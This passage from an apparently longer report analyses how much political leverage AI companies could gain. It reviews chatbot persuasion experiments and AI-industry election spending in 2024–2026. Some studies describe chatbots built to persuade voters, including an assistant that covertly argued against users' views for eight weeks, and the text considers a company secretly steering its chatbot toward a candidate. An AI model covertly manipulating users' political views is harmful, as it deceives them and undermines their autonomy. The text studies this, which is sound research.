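These tools save time and may especially help a first-time candidate with few staff, but none of them obviously determines who wins an election. Whether AI can persuade voters is a separate question from how much office work it can do, and the evidence on persuasion comes from experiments.

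A campaign that uses a model for drafting and analysis can replace it fairly easily. Bernard's comparison covers ten companies with AI products, and some models are free to download, so no company can withdraw them. In January 2024, OpenAI cut off a start-up that had built, for a super PAC, a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate. According to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the super PAC planned to try again with an open-source model.

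Records are much harder to move to a new supplier than prompts. Democrats have spent nine years trying to reduce their reliance on NGP VAN, even though rival products exist and many of the party's technologists want to leave. If campaigns connect several AI models to one database, the models' developers will compete with one another, but the campaigns will still depend on the database's owner. An AI developer that wanted politicians to depend on it would do better to store their voter records, donor lists and past conversations than to have the most capable model for a few months.

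Party loyalty also narrows the choice, since a Democrat cannot keep her voter records with a Republican vendor. Even in a market with many suppliers, she may be able to use only one or two. General AI developers mostly sell to both sides, which makes them easier to replace than NGP VAN. But it also means that a developer that quarrels with a governor can threaten to offer its engineers to her opponent, which NGP VAN cannot do.

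## Experiments on whether AI can win votes

A governor can owe her victory to an AI company only if its help won votes, or if she thinks it did. Most campaigning wins very few votes. Vargiu and Nai (2025) say in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. A conversation with an AI chatbot can change opinions much more, but most of the evidence comes from people researchers paid to have one.

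### Conversations about candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments run around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

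The American chatbots moved people's preferences by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They had more effect on people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. In about six minutes, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) estimate that this was roughly four times the effect of an average advertisement in the 2016 and 2020 elections. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

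Someone can move 3.9 points towards Harris and still vote for Trump, so Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points after conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after conversations with the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. When the researchers told the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, his gain fell to 2.5 points.

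The American effects were probably smaller because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump. The largest shift in opinion came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. If chatbots are most persuasive when opinions are unsettled, an AI company's help should be worth most to a little-known candidate in a primary, where voters can't simply follow their party.

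### Debaters, canvassers and advertisements

A campaign without AI can still use people to persuade voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI model. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

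| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight hours researching them. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters improved by one point, which could be due to chance.

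The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Doorstep volunteers can talk much faster than debaters can type, so AI may have less of an advantage over them than these results suggest.

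The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

AI can also get people to act on views they already hold. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The increase was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who didn't. The prompts and models that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures.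 A campaign might therefore gain as much from getting its own supporters to vote as from converting its opponent's, and experiments on opinions are a poor guide to which AI system would be best at getting supporters to vote.

Chatbots also did better than campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that states charge residents by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for a video of someone arguing for it. They reduced support for a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. An advertisement in an earlier experiment reduced it by about 5.9 points, after an adjustment for differences between the participants.

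The video lasted at most a minute, however, while the chatbot wrote more than 600 words in a typical conversation. Campaigns can also show a video to people waiting to watch football, but they can't make them discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot for 15 minutes.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change the political views of people who were using it for their own purposes. They built an assistant that could search the web, write code and make images, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments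 to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of those groups finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

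Few people raise politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because people do ask about jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested financial topics to discuss, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered it. Candidates would come up even less often. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude. Only about one conversation in 10,000 asked for advice on how to vote.

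The argument was also weak when it appeared. The assistant mentioned basic income in passing, using about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that covert persuasion moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to argue were no more persuaded than the rest.

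To get a larger effect, a company would have to argue more openly, which would put users off. Users in the covert group were already more likely to call the assistant biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people find a model less convincing if they think it is partisan. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people are also harder to persuade when they learn that a chatbot is trying to persuade them.

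A model's ordinary political leanings seem to have little effect on people's views. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models instructed to argue one side moved people by more than 10 points compared with uninstructed models. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, even though many took strongly partisan positions on particular issues. An operator would therefore have to help a candidate deliberately, and outsiders could look for signs of this by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions.

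Velez and colleagues may have underestimated what a determined company could do, because they told the assistant to be subtle and did not train a model specifically to persuade. But they picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

### How many votes this could change

A campaign that used AI openly would have to get voters to talk to it. The following example shows what it might gain. All three numbers are assumptions:

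- 300,000 people vote.
- The campaign gets 10 percent of them, or 30,000 people, to have an open conversation with its chatbot.
- The conversation has a lasting effect of 2 points, meaning that 2 in every 100 of these people vote for the candidate when they otherwise would not have.

The candidate gains 30,000 × 0.02 = 600 votes, or 0.2 percent of the total. Her lead over her opponent grows by 0.2 points if those 600 people would otherwise have voted for a minor candidate, and by 0.4 points if they would have voted for her opponent, because he also loses 600 votes. The chatbot changes the result only if she wins by less than that increase. A governor who won by one point, or 3,000 votes, would have won without it.

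The 2 points come from a follow-up survey in September 2026, in which Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. These opinions were about policies, but opinions about candidates may be harder to change. In the American presidential experiment, stated votes moved by only about 2 points immediately after the conversation. The effects of conversations in the last week of a campaign would have less time to wear off, so a lesser-known candidate might gain more.

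Reaching 10 percent of voters may be the most optimistic of the three assumptions. 30,000 conversations would take 7,000 hours of voters' time if each lasted 14 minutes, the typical length in the debater experiments.

| Voters reached | Lasting shift among them | Votes gained | Largest deficit this could overturn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2 points | 120 | 0.08 points |
| 10% | 2 points | 600 | 0.4 points |
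| 30% | 2 points | 1,800 | 1.2 points |
| 10% | 7 points | 2,100 | 1.4 points |

The last column assumes that all these people would otherwise have voted for her opponent. The governor could owe a one-point win to the chatbot only in the bottom two rows. One requires nearly a third of voters to talk to it, and the other requires an effect as large as the one for Poilievre in Canada to last until people vote.

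A company that helps many candidates has a better chance of deciding at least one race. Suppose it backs 100 candidates. Without its help, their results would be spread evenly from a 10-point loss to a 10-point win. If its help improves each result by 0.4 points, about two of them would win because of it. Two seats can decide who controls a legislature. But the company could not know in advance which two candidates it would save, and the other winners would not owe it their victories.

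The candidate might also have won the same 600 votes without AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with AI and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. Winning 600 votes would therefore cost $60,000 by traditional methods, and AI would save the campaign $16,000 to $31,000. Newer models may reduce the cost per vote further. But by Blau's measure, which compares a supplier's help with the next-best alternative, the candidate would owe the AI supplier little.

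### When both candidates have AI

If the governor's opponent has an equally good chatbot and reaches just as many voters, the two gains of 600 votes cancel out. Neither candidate then owes the victory to AI, but a candidate who gave it up would fall 600 votes behind. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the debater experiments, argue that this could give considerable leverage to the companies that build and control the best systems. A company could influence the result by deciding which positions its models will argue for. For example, its model might defend one candidate's tax plan and refuse to defend the other's.

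An AI company's leverage over a candidate depends on how many votes the candidate would lose by switching to another company. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinions by 18.7 points on average, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. But each model did better with some instructions than with others. Claude moved opinions by 20.3 points when told to rely on information. GPT-5 did worse with that instruction, but moved opinions by 20.4 points when simply told to persuade people. A campaign that knew how to instruct each model would have lost no persuasive effect by replacing Claude with GPT-5.

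Even switching from the best model to the worst might lose a candidate few votes. Grok's best result was 13.7 points, 6.7 points less than GPT-5's. In the follow-up survey, about 15 percent of the AI's effect remained. If the same share of the difference between the models lasted, the candidate would lose one point among the people she reached, or about 300 votes out of 300,000 in the example above.

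A campaign could also use an open model, which anyone can download. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 conversations. Few campaigns could do this alone, but a consultant could do it once and sell the result to many.

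Open models can now come fairly close without such training. Before their field experiment, Velez and colleagues tested the two models behind their assistant in single open conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions by 0.815 standard deviations and the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, by 0.56, or about 69 percent as much. Suppose the best help is worth 10 to the governor and the free alternative 6.9. With the same patience as before and no threat, the largest favour she would grant to keep the best help falls from 6 to about 1.9. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also reports that three of the top four persuaders were open models, but they were persuading another AI model playing a voter, which is weaker evidence about people.

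A company could still pull ahead by training a model to persuade and keeping it private. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points to a model's effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. To catch up, a rival might therefore need to learn how the company trained its model, not just build a larger one.

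Several companies together could have more leverage than any one of them. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, run in late 2025, the models refused to persuade someone in only one of about 4,800 conversations, so the four companies were not using this leverage in that setting. If all four enforced rules like OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots that talk to voters, candidates would have to rely on open models. Candidates who wanted the ban lifted would then have a reason to please the companies, but a ban that applied equally to everyone would not favour any particular candidate.

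Competition weakens a company less if it already has an audience. Any developer can supply a persuasive model, but the hard part is getting voters into a conversation, and only a few companies run an assistant that millions of people use every day. The field experiment suggests that such a company would gain little by covertly arguing for a candidate. It could instead openly invite its users to talk about the election, which would reach more people but also show the other candidate which side it was on.

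### Help that a politician can see

If a company secretly had its chatbot argue for the governor, she would see only that she had won. For her to be grateful, the company would have to tell her what it had done, and she would have to believe it. Telling her would also risk her revealing the scheme to the chatbot's users.

She would have trouble checking the claim. To have a good chance of detecting a 2-point difference in support, her campaign would have to survey about 10,000 voters who had talked to the chatbot and 10,000 similar voters who hadn't. That is far more than most state campaigns can afford, so she would probably have to rely on the company's own account.

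This makes it easier for a company to exaggerate what it did. It could truthfully tell a politician that one conversation with a chatbot moved opinions by 21 points in a randomised experiment, and leave out how quickly such effects fade and how few people start the conversation. Cambridge Analytica made similar claims with much weaker evidence.

A company that helped with turnout could more easily prove its value. American voter records show who voted, though not for whom, so a campaign could offer the chatbot to a random half of its supporters and later count how many in each half had voted. If turnout was higher in the half offered the chatbot, the governor would have good evidence that she owed the company something. She would also know roughly how many votes it had won her, and could compare that with the number won by a union's volunteers or a rival's software.

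## AI money in American elections, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, people who own or run AI companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on American elections. Most of it came from Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI and the social network X and helped Donald Trump win back the presidency in 2024. Trump has had almost two years to return the favour. Other AI investors and executives funded super PACs that backed some candidates for Congress in 2026 and attacked others. The newly elected candidates have not yet had a chance to return any favours.

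### What Musk gave Trump

Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024 and spent more than $290 million on his campaign, according to *Trump Issues Ominous Warning After Musk's MAGA Break-Up* (Esposito, 2026). Musk held town halls in swing states, and his super PAC paid people to knock on doors.

It is harder to put a price on what X did. Musk promoted Trump to about 200 million followers and interviewed him live on X. In September, X blocked links to a hacked file that Trump's campaign had compiled on his running mate, JD Vance, and suspended the journalist who had published it. The researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts jumped at about the time he endorsed Trump, and rose more than views of posts from other prominent accounts. X may have started to favour his posts, or readers may have become more curious about him once he joined the campaign.

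The two men later disagreed about whether this help had mattered. In June 2025, Trump said he would have won Pennsylvania without Musk. Musk wrote that Trump would have lost the election without him, and complained of "such ingratitude". Trump won by 312 electoral votes to 226, so he would still have become president without Pennsylvania's 19. Musk's claim is true only if his help decided several states.

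### What Musk got

Trump put Musk in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal agencies, including some that regulated Musk's companies. Few donors have had so much power over a government. But Musk's companies already did a lot of business with the government, and some of what they gained did not depend on Trump's gratitude.

| What happened | Did it depend on Musk's help in 2024? |
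| --- | --- |
| Trump put Musk in charge of DOGE | Almost certainly |
| Trump chose Jared Isaacman, an ally of Musk, to run NASA | Probably |
| The government opened a rural internet programme to more satellite services, such as Musk's Starlink | Unclear, since many Republicans already wanted this |
| The Space Force assigned SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, launches worth about $5.9 billion | Probably not, since SpaceX was already the leading launch company |
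| The Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million | Probably not, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic got contracts of the same size |

The xAI contract is especially informative because it came in July 2025, a month after Musk and Trump had fallen out.

Musk also failed to get several things he wanted. He recommended Howard Lutnick for Treasury secretary, but Trump chose Scott Bessent. He opposed Trump's tariffs, but Trump went ahead with them. Trump also signed his main tax and spending bill after Musk attacked it for adding to the national debt. The bill ended a tax credit of up to $7,500 for people who bought electric cars, including those made by Musk's company Tesla.

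Trump and Musk broke publicly on June 5, 2025, over the bill and Trump's threats to cancel Musk's government business (Scribner, 2026, *Trump backs Elon Musk in latest MAGA breakup*). Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, then took this back within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. The government's dependence on Musk's companies therefore protected them, and that dependence would have existed even if he had never given Trump money.

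Musk also tried to use fear, promising to fund primary challengers against Republicans who voted for the bill. Only two House Republicans and three Republican senators voted against the final version. A similar threat had seemed to work in December 2024, when Musk attacked a spending bill on X and Republican leaders dropped it. But Trump had opposed that bill too. In July 2025, Republicans who gave in to Musk would have had to defy Trump, who could also support their primary opponents. Musk's threats seem to have relied on Trump's power as well as his own money.

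### Musk's second election

Musk and Trump later made up. They met at the funeral of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, and in October 2026 Trump gave Musk the National Medal of Science. Trump had withdrawn Isaacman's nomination in May 2025, the day after he and Musk marked the end of Musk's government job, but he nominated Isaacman again that November.

Musk then spent even more on the 2026 midterms than he had on Trump. *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that he had spent about $366 million by mid-October, and Esposito puts the final sum at $446 million. *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (MPR News, 2026) reports that $158 million of it went to the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates. Musk was worth about $1 trillion, so $446 million was roughly the same share of his wealth as $45 would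 be for someone with $100,000.

The Republicans lost both houses of Congress. *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand* (Barrow, 2026) reports that about $200 million of Musk's money had supported Ken Paxton, who lost the Senate race in Texas. Two weeks after the election, Musk said that he was "not MAGA", meaning not part of Trump's movement, and that he felt "pretty foolish" about the money. He added that the result might have been much worse without it, which suggests that a donor can be as unsure as a politician about what his help achieved.

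Trump called Musk a friend with good intentions but warned that when people veer from MAGA, "they don't do very well", as Shoaib (2026) reports in *Trump warns Musk after "I'm not MAGA" declaration*. Musk had provided more than $700 million of help over two elections. Democrats will run Congress from January and have promised to investigate technology companies' dealings with Trump's administration. After Musk changed his tone, Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego told him that he would still get a subpoena.

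Musk's help therefore gave him a few months of extraordinary power, which ended soon after he opposed something Trump wanted. The third of the four steps to lasting power failed, because Trump's debt to Musk did not last once their interests differed. The fourth step is doubtful too. Musk had more money to spend in 2026, but mainly because SpaceX and Tesla shares had risen, and spending more did not bring him more power.

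### The cryptocurrency industry's example

The AI super PACs of 2026 copied Fairshake, a group that cryptocurrency companies and investors used in 2024. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes its method as building a huge reserve of money, punishing candidates who opposed the rules the industry wanted, and giving to allies and potential allies in both parties. Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. They spent about $40 million of this campaigning against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate banking committee and distrusted cryptocurrency, and he lost. The advertisements hardly mentioned cryptocurrency, which few voters cared about.

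The crypto industry won several favourable decisions from the federal government in 2025. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, one of Fairshake's main funders. Congress repealed a tax reporting rule that the industry disliked. In July, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens that companies promise to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for the act.

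Fairshake's spending probably doesn't explain all of this. Trump had courted the industry during his campaign, and his family had started a cryptocurrency business, so he had other reasons to help. But the GENIUS Act could not have passed with Republican votes alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Gallego and Elissa Slotkin were among the Democrats who voted for it, and Fairshake had spent about $10 million to help each of them win in 2024.

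These votes look like repayment, but Fairshake may have chosen Gallego and Slotkin because they were already open to the industry's ideas. Gallego had also joined other Democrats in May in blocking the bill until its supporters agreed to changes, so he was not simply doing as he was told. Most of the 18 Democrats had received much less help or none. Some may have agreed with the bill, while others may have feared being targeted as Brown had been.

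Senators also had little to lose by voting for the GENIUS Act, since few voters would have punished them over stablecoins. In the inequality for repayment, c is the politician's loss from granting a favour. AI companies would soon find that politicians had much more to lose by doing them favours.

### Two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised funding. Its main backers were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had also funded Fairshake, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. One of its super PACs, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. It has an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Molly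 White's newsletter, Citation Needed.

Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Public First wants stronger safeguards and protection for whistleblowers, and it wants states to keep their power over AI. It also has separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU (2026).

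Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First Action from spending Anthropic's gifts on elections. But the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. That money may have come from other donors, but if Anthropic's gifts paid for the nonprofit's other work, they left more of those donors' money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's super PAC.

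Brockman and his wife, not OpenAI, donated to Leading the Future, although news reports often called it "OpenAI's" super PAC. A politician who felt indebted for the money would owe Brockman, who might not want the same things as OpenAI's staff. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many of the staff objected, and that their protests led Brockman to withdraw a further $25 million. Ron Conway, another early donor, regretted giving anything. Politicians have less reason to fear an AI company's threats if its own employees can stop the money.

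### Early wins, and Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first three candidates all won. In the Republican primaries of March 2026, it spent at least $500,000 on each of them, two in Texas and one in North Carolina, all in seats that by then favoured Republicans (Axios, *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026). Public First's candidates had more mixed results, and several faced runoffs.

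One of the Texas winners was Chris Gober, who had been the chief lawyer for Musk's super PAC. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf, according to The Texas Tribune. One of its ads called him a "MAGA warrior" and never mentioned AI. Most of his voters don't know who paid for it, though Gober does. This secrecy makes a favour easier to return, since candidates in the re-election game run by Dalmia and colleagues repaid an unpopular backer more when nobody could see.

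The largest fight was in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers part of Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future made him its main target and spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary in June. Public First spent more supporting him. Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39 percent of the vote.

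This was not much of a victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety. On election night he told the two companies that he would not take his cues from either of them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He has since called for aggressive federal regulation of AI companies.

Leading the Future's $8 million of attacks on Bores, Lasher's closest rival, helped Lasher, but he owed the group no gratitude because its aim was to hurt Bores. Lasher had also received $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York City, and was expected to win. If he felt indebted to anyone for his victory, it was probably Bloomberg.

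The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved. Calvin favours AI regulation, so he has a reason to say the attacks backfired. Public First's spending also made Bores better known. Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

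### Attacks as a warning

An attack on one candidate can still be worthwhile if it frightens others. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work for Google, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted politicians to know they would become targets if they pushed for regulation without consulting the industry. Public First wanted them to know it would support them if they did. The two messages partly cancel out. A legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill could see that Bores had drawn $8 million in attacks but far more in support.

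Chamon and Kaplan argued that threats may work without being carried out, so the legislators most afraid of Leading the Future may be ones it never attacked. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that policymakers of all kinds would probably listen to an industry that had spent so much, and might be afraid to anger it.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, faced a decision much like the one in the hypothetical case. She signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after negotiating changes that reduced the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Leading the Future had announced its campaign against Bores a month earlier. Hochul may have feared becoming the group's next target, been persuaded by the companies' lobbyists, or thought the original fines were too high.

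Candidates' public behaviour in 2026 suggests that they feared voters more than AI super PACs. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He campaigned against AI money and won a seat in the state senate. By October, candidates in several races were competing to look tough on AI, Sledge said in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

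### Why the totals differ

AI super PACs spent $79 million in 68 House and Senate races over the whole election cycle, according to Molly White's tracker (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Other counts are lower, mostly because they stopped earlier or included fewer groups. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), for example, used filings through the end of September.

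| Total | What it includes | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over $50 million | Both sides' AI super PACs, up to late June | Rogelberg |
| About $50 million | $29 million from groups that favour the industry and $21 million from groups sceptical of AI | Rouhandeh |
| $59.2 million | Only the two main networks, up to late October | The Intercept |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 races, whole cycle | Stan |

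Rouhandeh's count probably leaves out the money spent on Bores. He received more than anyone, but he is not one of the two candidates it lists as having more than $1 million in support from the sceptical groups.

Estimates of the support for Bores differ for similar reasons. Stan reports about $15 million from Public First. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent by the two networks for and against Bores, which leaves about $13 million from Public First. Rogelberg's $19 million includes every super PAC that backed Bores for the sake of AI safety.

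Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but Citation Needed found only $75.1 million in its federal filings by June. The larger figure may include donations to the nonprofit and pledges, such as the money Brockman later withdrew. By mid-October the network had spent $28.4 million on races, so any politicians who feared a $140 million war chest feared a sum about five times what it had spent.

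### Safe seats

The networks became much more cautious after the primaries. By late October they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election. Sledge calculated that 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats.

A super PAC can achieve a high win rate without changing many results by backing safe candidates. Suppose it supports 20 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning, and its spending raises each chance to 99 percent. On average, about 20 of them will win, but the spending will have caused only 0.2 of those wins. If it instead backs 20 candidates who each have a 45 percent chance, and raises each chance to 50 percent, only 10 will win on average, but the spending will have caused one of those wins. Candidates who would have won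 anyway have little reason to feel that they owe their seats to the super PAC.

Counts of wins can therefore be misleading. White, in *Election results*, found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats where they had spent money in the primaries, or 91 percent, but that only 72 percent of the money had gone to the winning side. The groups won most of the cheap races and lost some of the expensive ones, where the outcome was more in doubt.

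If Leading the Future created any lasting obligations, they are probably in open seats such as Gober's. The district is safe for Republicans, but the primary was competitive, and whoever wins it may stay in Congress for decades. However, Gober already wanted less regulation. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the super PACs' strategy was to elect "kindred spirits", which means backing candidates who already agree with them rather than trying to change politicians' views.

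A member of Congress with a safe seat can still be useful to the industry. Sledge suggested that the aim may be "to buy themselves a few friends", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. These members only have to be willing to hear from donors, who are already good at getting meetings, and don't have to feel grateful for their election.

### The loss in South Carolina

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election race went to support Darline Graham, a Republican appointed to the Senate in July after the death of her brother, Lindsey Graham. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million to support her, more than 5 percent of what the two networks had spent by late October. Sledge may therefore have classed South Carolina as a safe state because it usually elects Republicans easily, or much of the money may have arrived too late for his count.

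Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. A group supporting Democratic Senate candidates ran an advertisement saying data centres were paying for Graham's campaign to avoid regulation. Graham, who lost the race, had said in a debate that the country needed to build data centres, while seven in ten Americans told the polling company Gallup that they would oppose one in their area.

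She might have lost even without the AI industry's help, since Republicans did badly almost everywhere and were also defending an unpopular war with Iran. But the money gave Andrews a good line of attack, so b, the value of the company's help to the politician in the inequality, may have been negative. A company whose support loses votes has little to offer a candidate and little leverage from threatening to withdraw it. Some wealthy AI donors held back for this reason, according to *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026).

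Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, welcomed data centres when he was the state's lieutenant governor. In the Senate, he tried to adapt to their unpopularity by sponsoring a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades they need. Groups sceptical of AI still spent more against him than against anyone else. Politicians who once supported the industry can abandon it when its projects become unpopular.

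### What the two sides said

OpenAI's Sam Altman, himself a donor to several members of Congress, remarked in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

After the election, Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". That is partly true, but most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, so voters were not simply choosing between the two networks' positions. Public First also lost the race it spent the most on. Kovacevich thought the group had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

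Leading the Future had instead judged itself by the sympathetic politicians it helped to elect. In March it said that its three winners would be "champions for innovation in Congress", and in the summer that it was building a "deep bench" of such politicians. By that measure it had some success, because it helped several sympathetic candidates win primaries in safe seats. But by the end of the election it had just over $20 million left, Democrats had won Congress, and voters were more hostile to AI than when the group started.

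### The attempts to override state laws

The AI industry's main request to Congress has been a federal law that overrides state laws on AI. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing many of those state laws. Senator Ted Cruz tried to keep a version of the ban in the Senate's bill by tying it to federal money for broadband, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn, but congressional leaders left it out.

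Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states with such laws. An executive order cannot override state law, so in March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to do it. By the midterms, Hashim and Irwin considered it politically untenable to override state AI laws without an equally strong federal standard.

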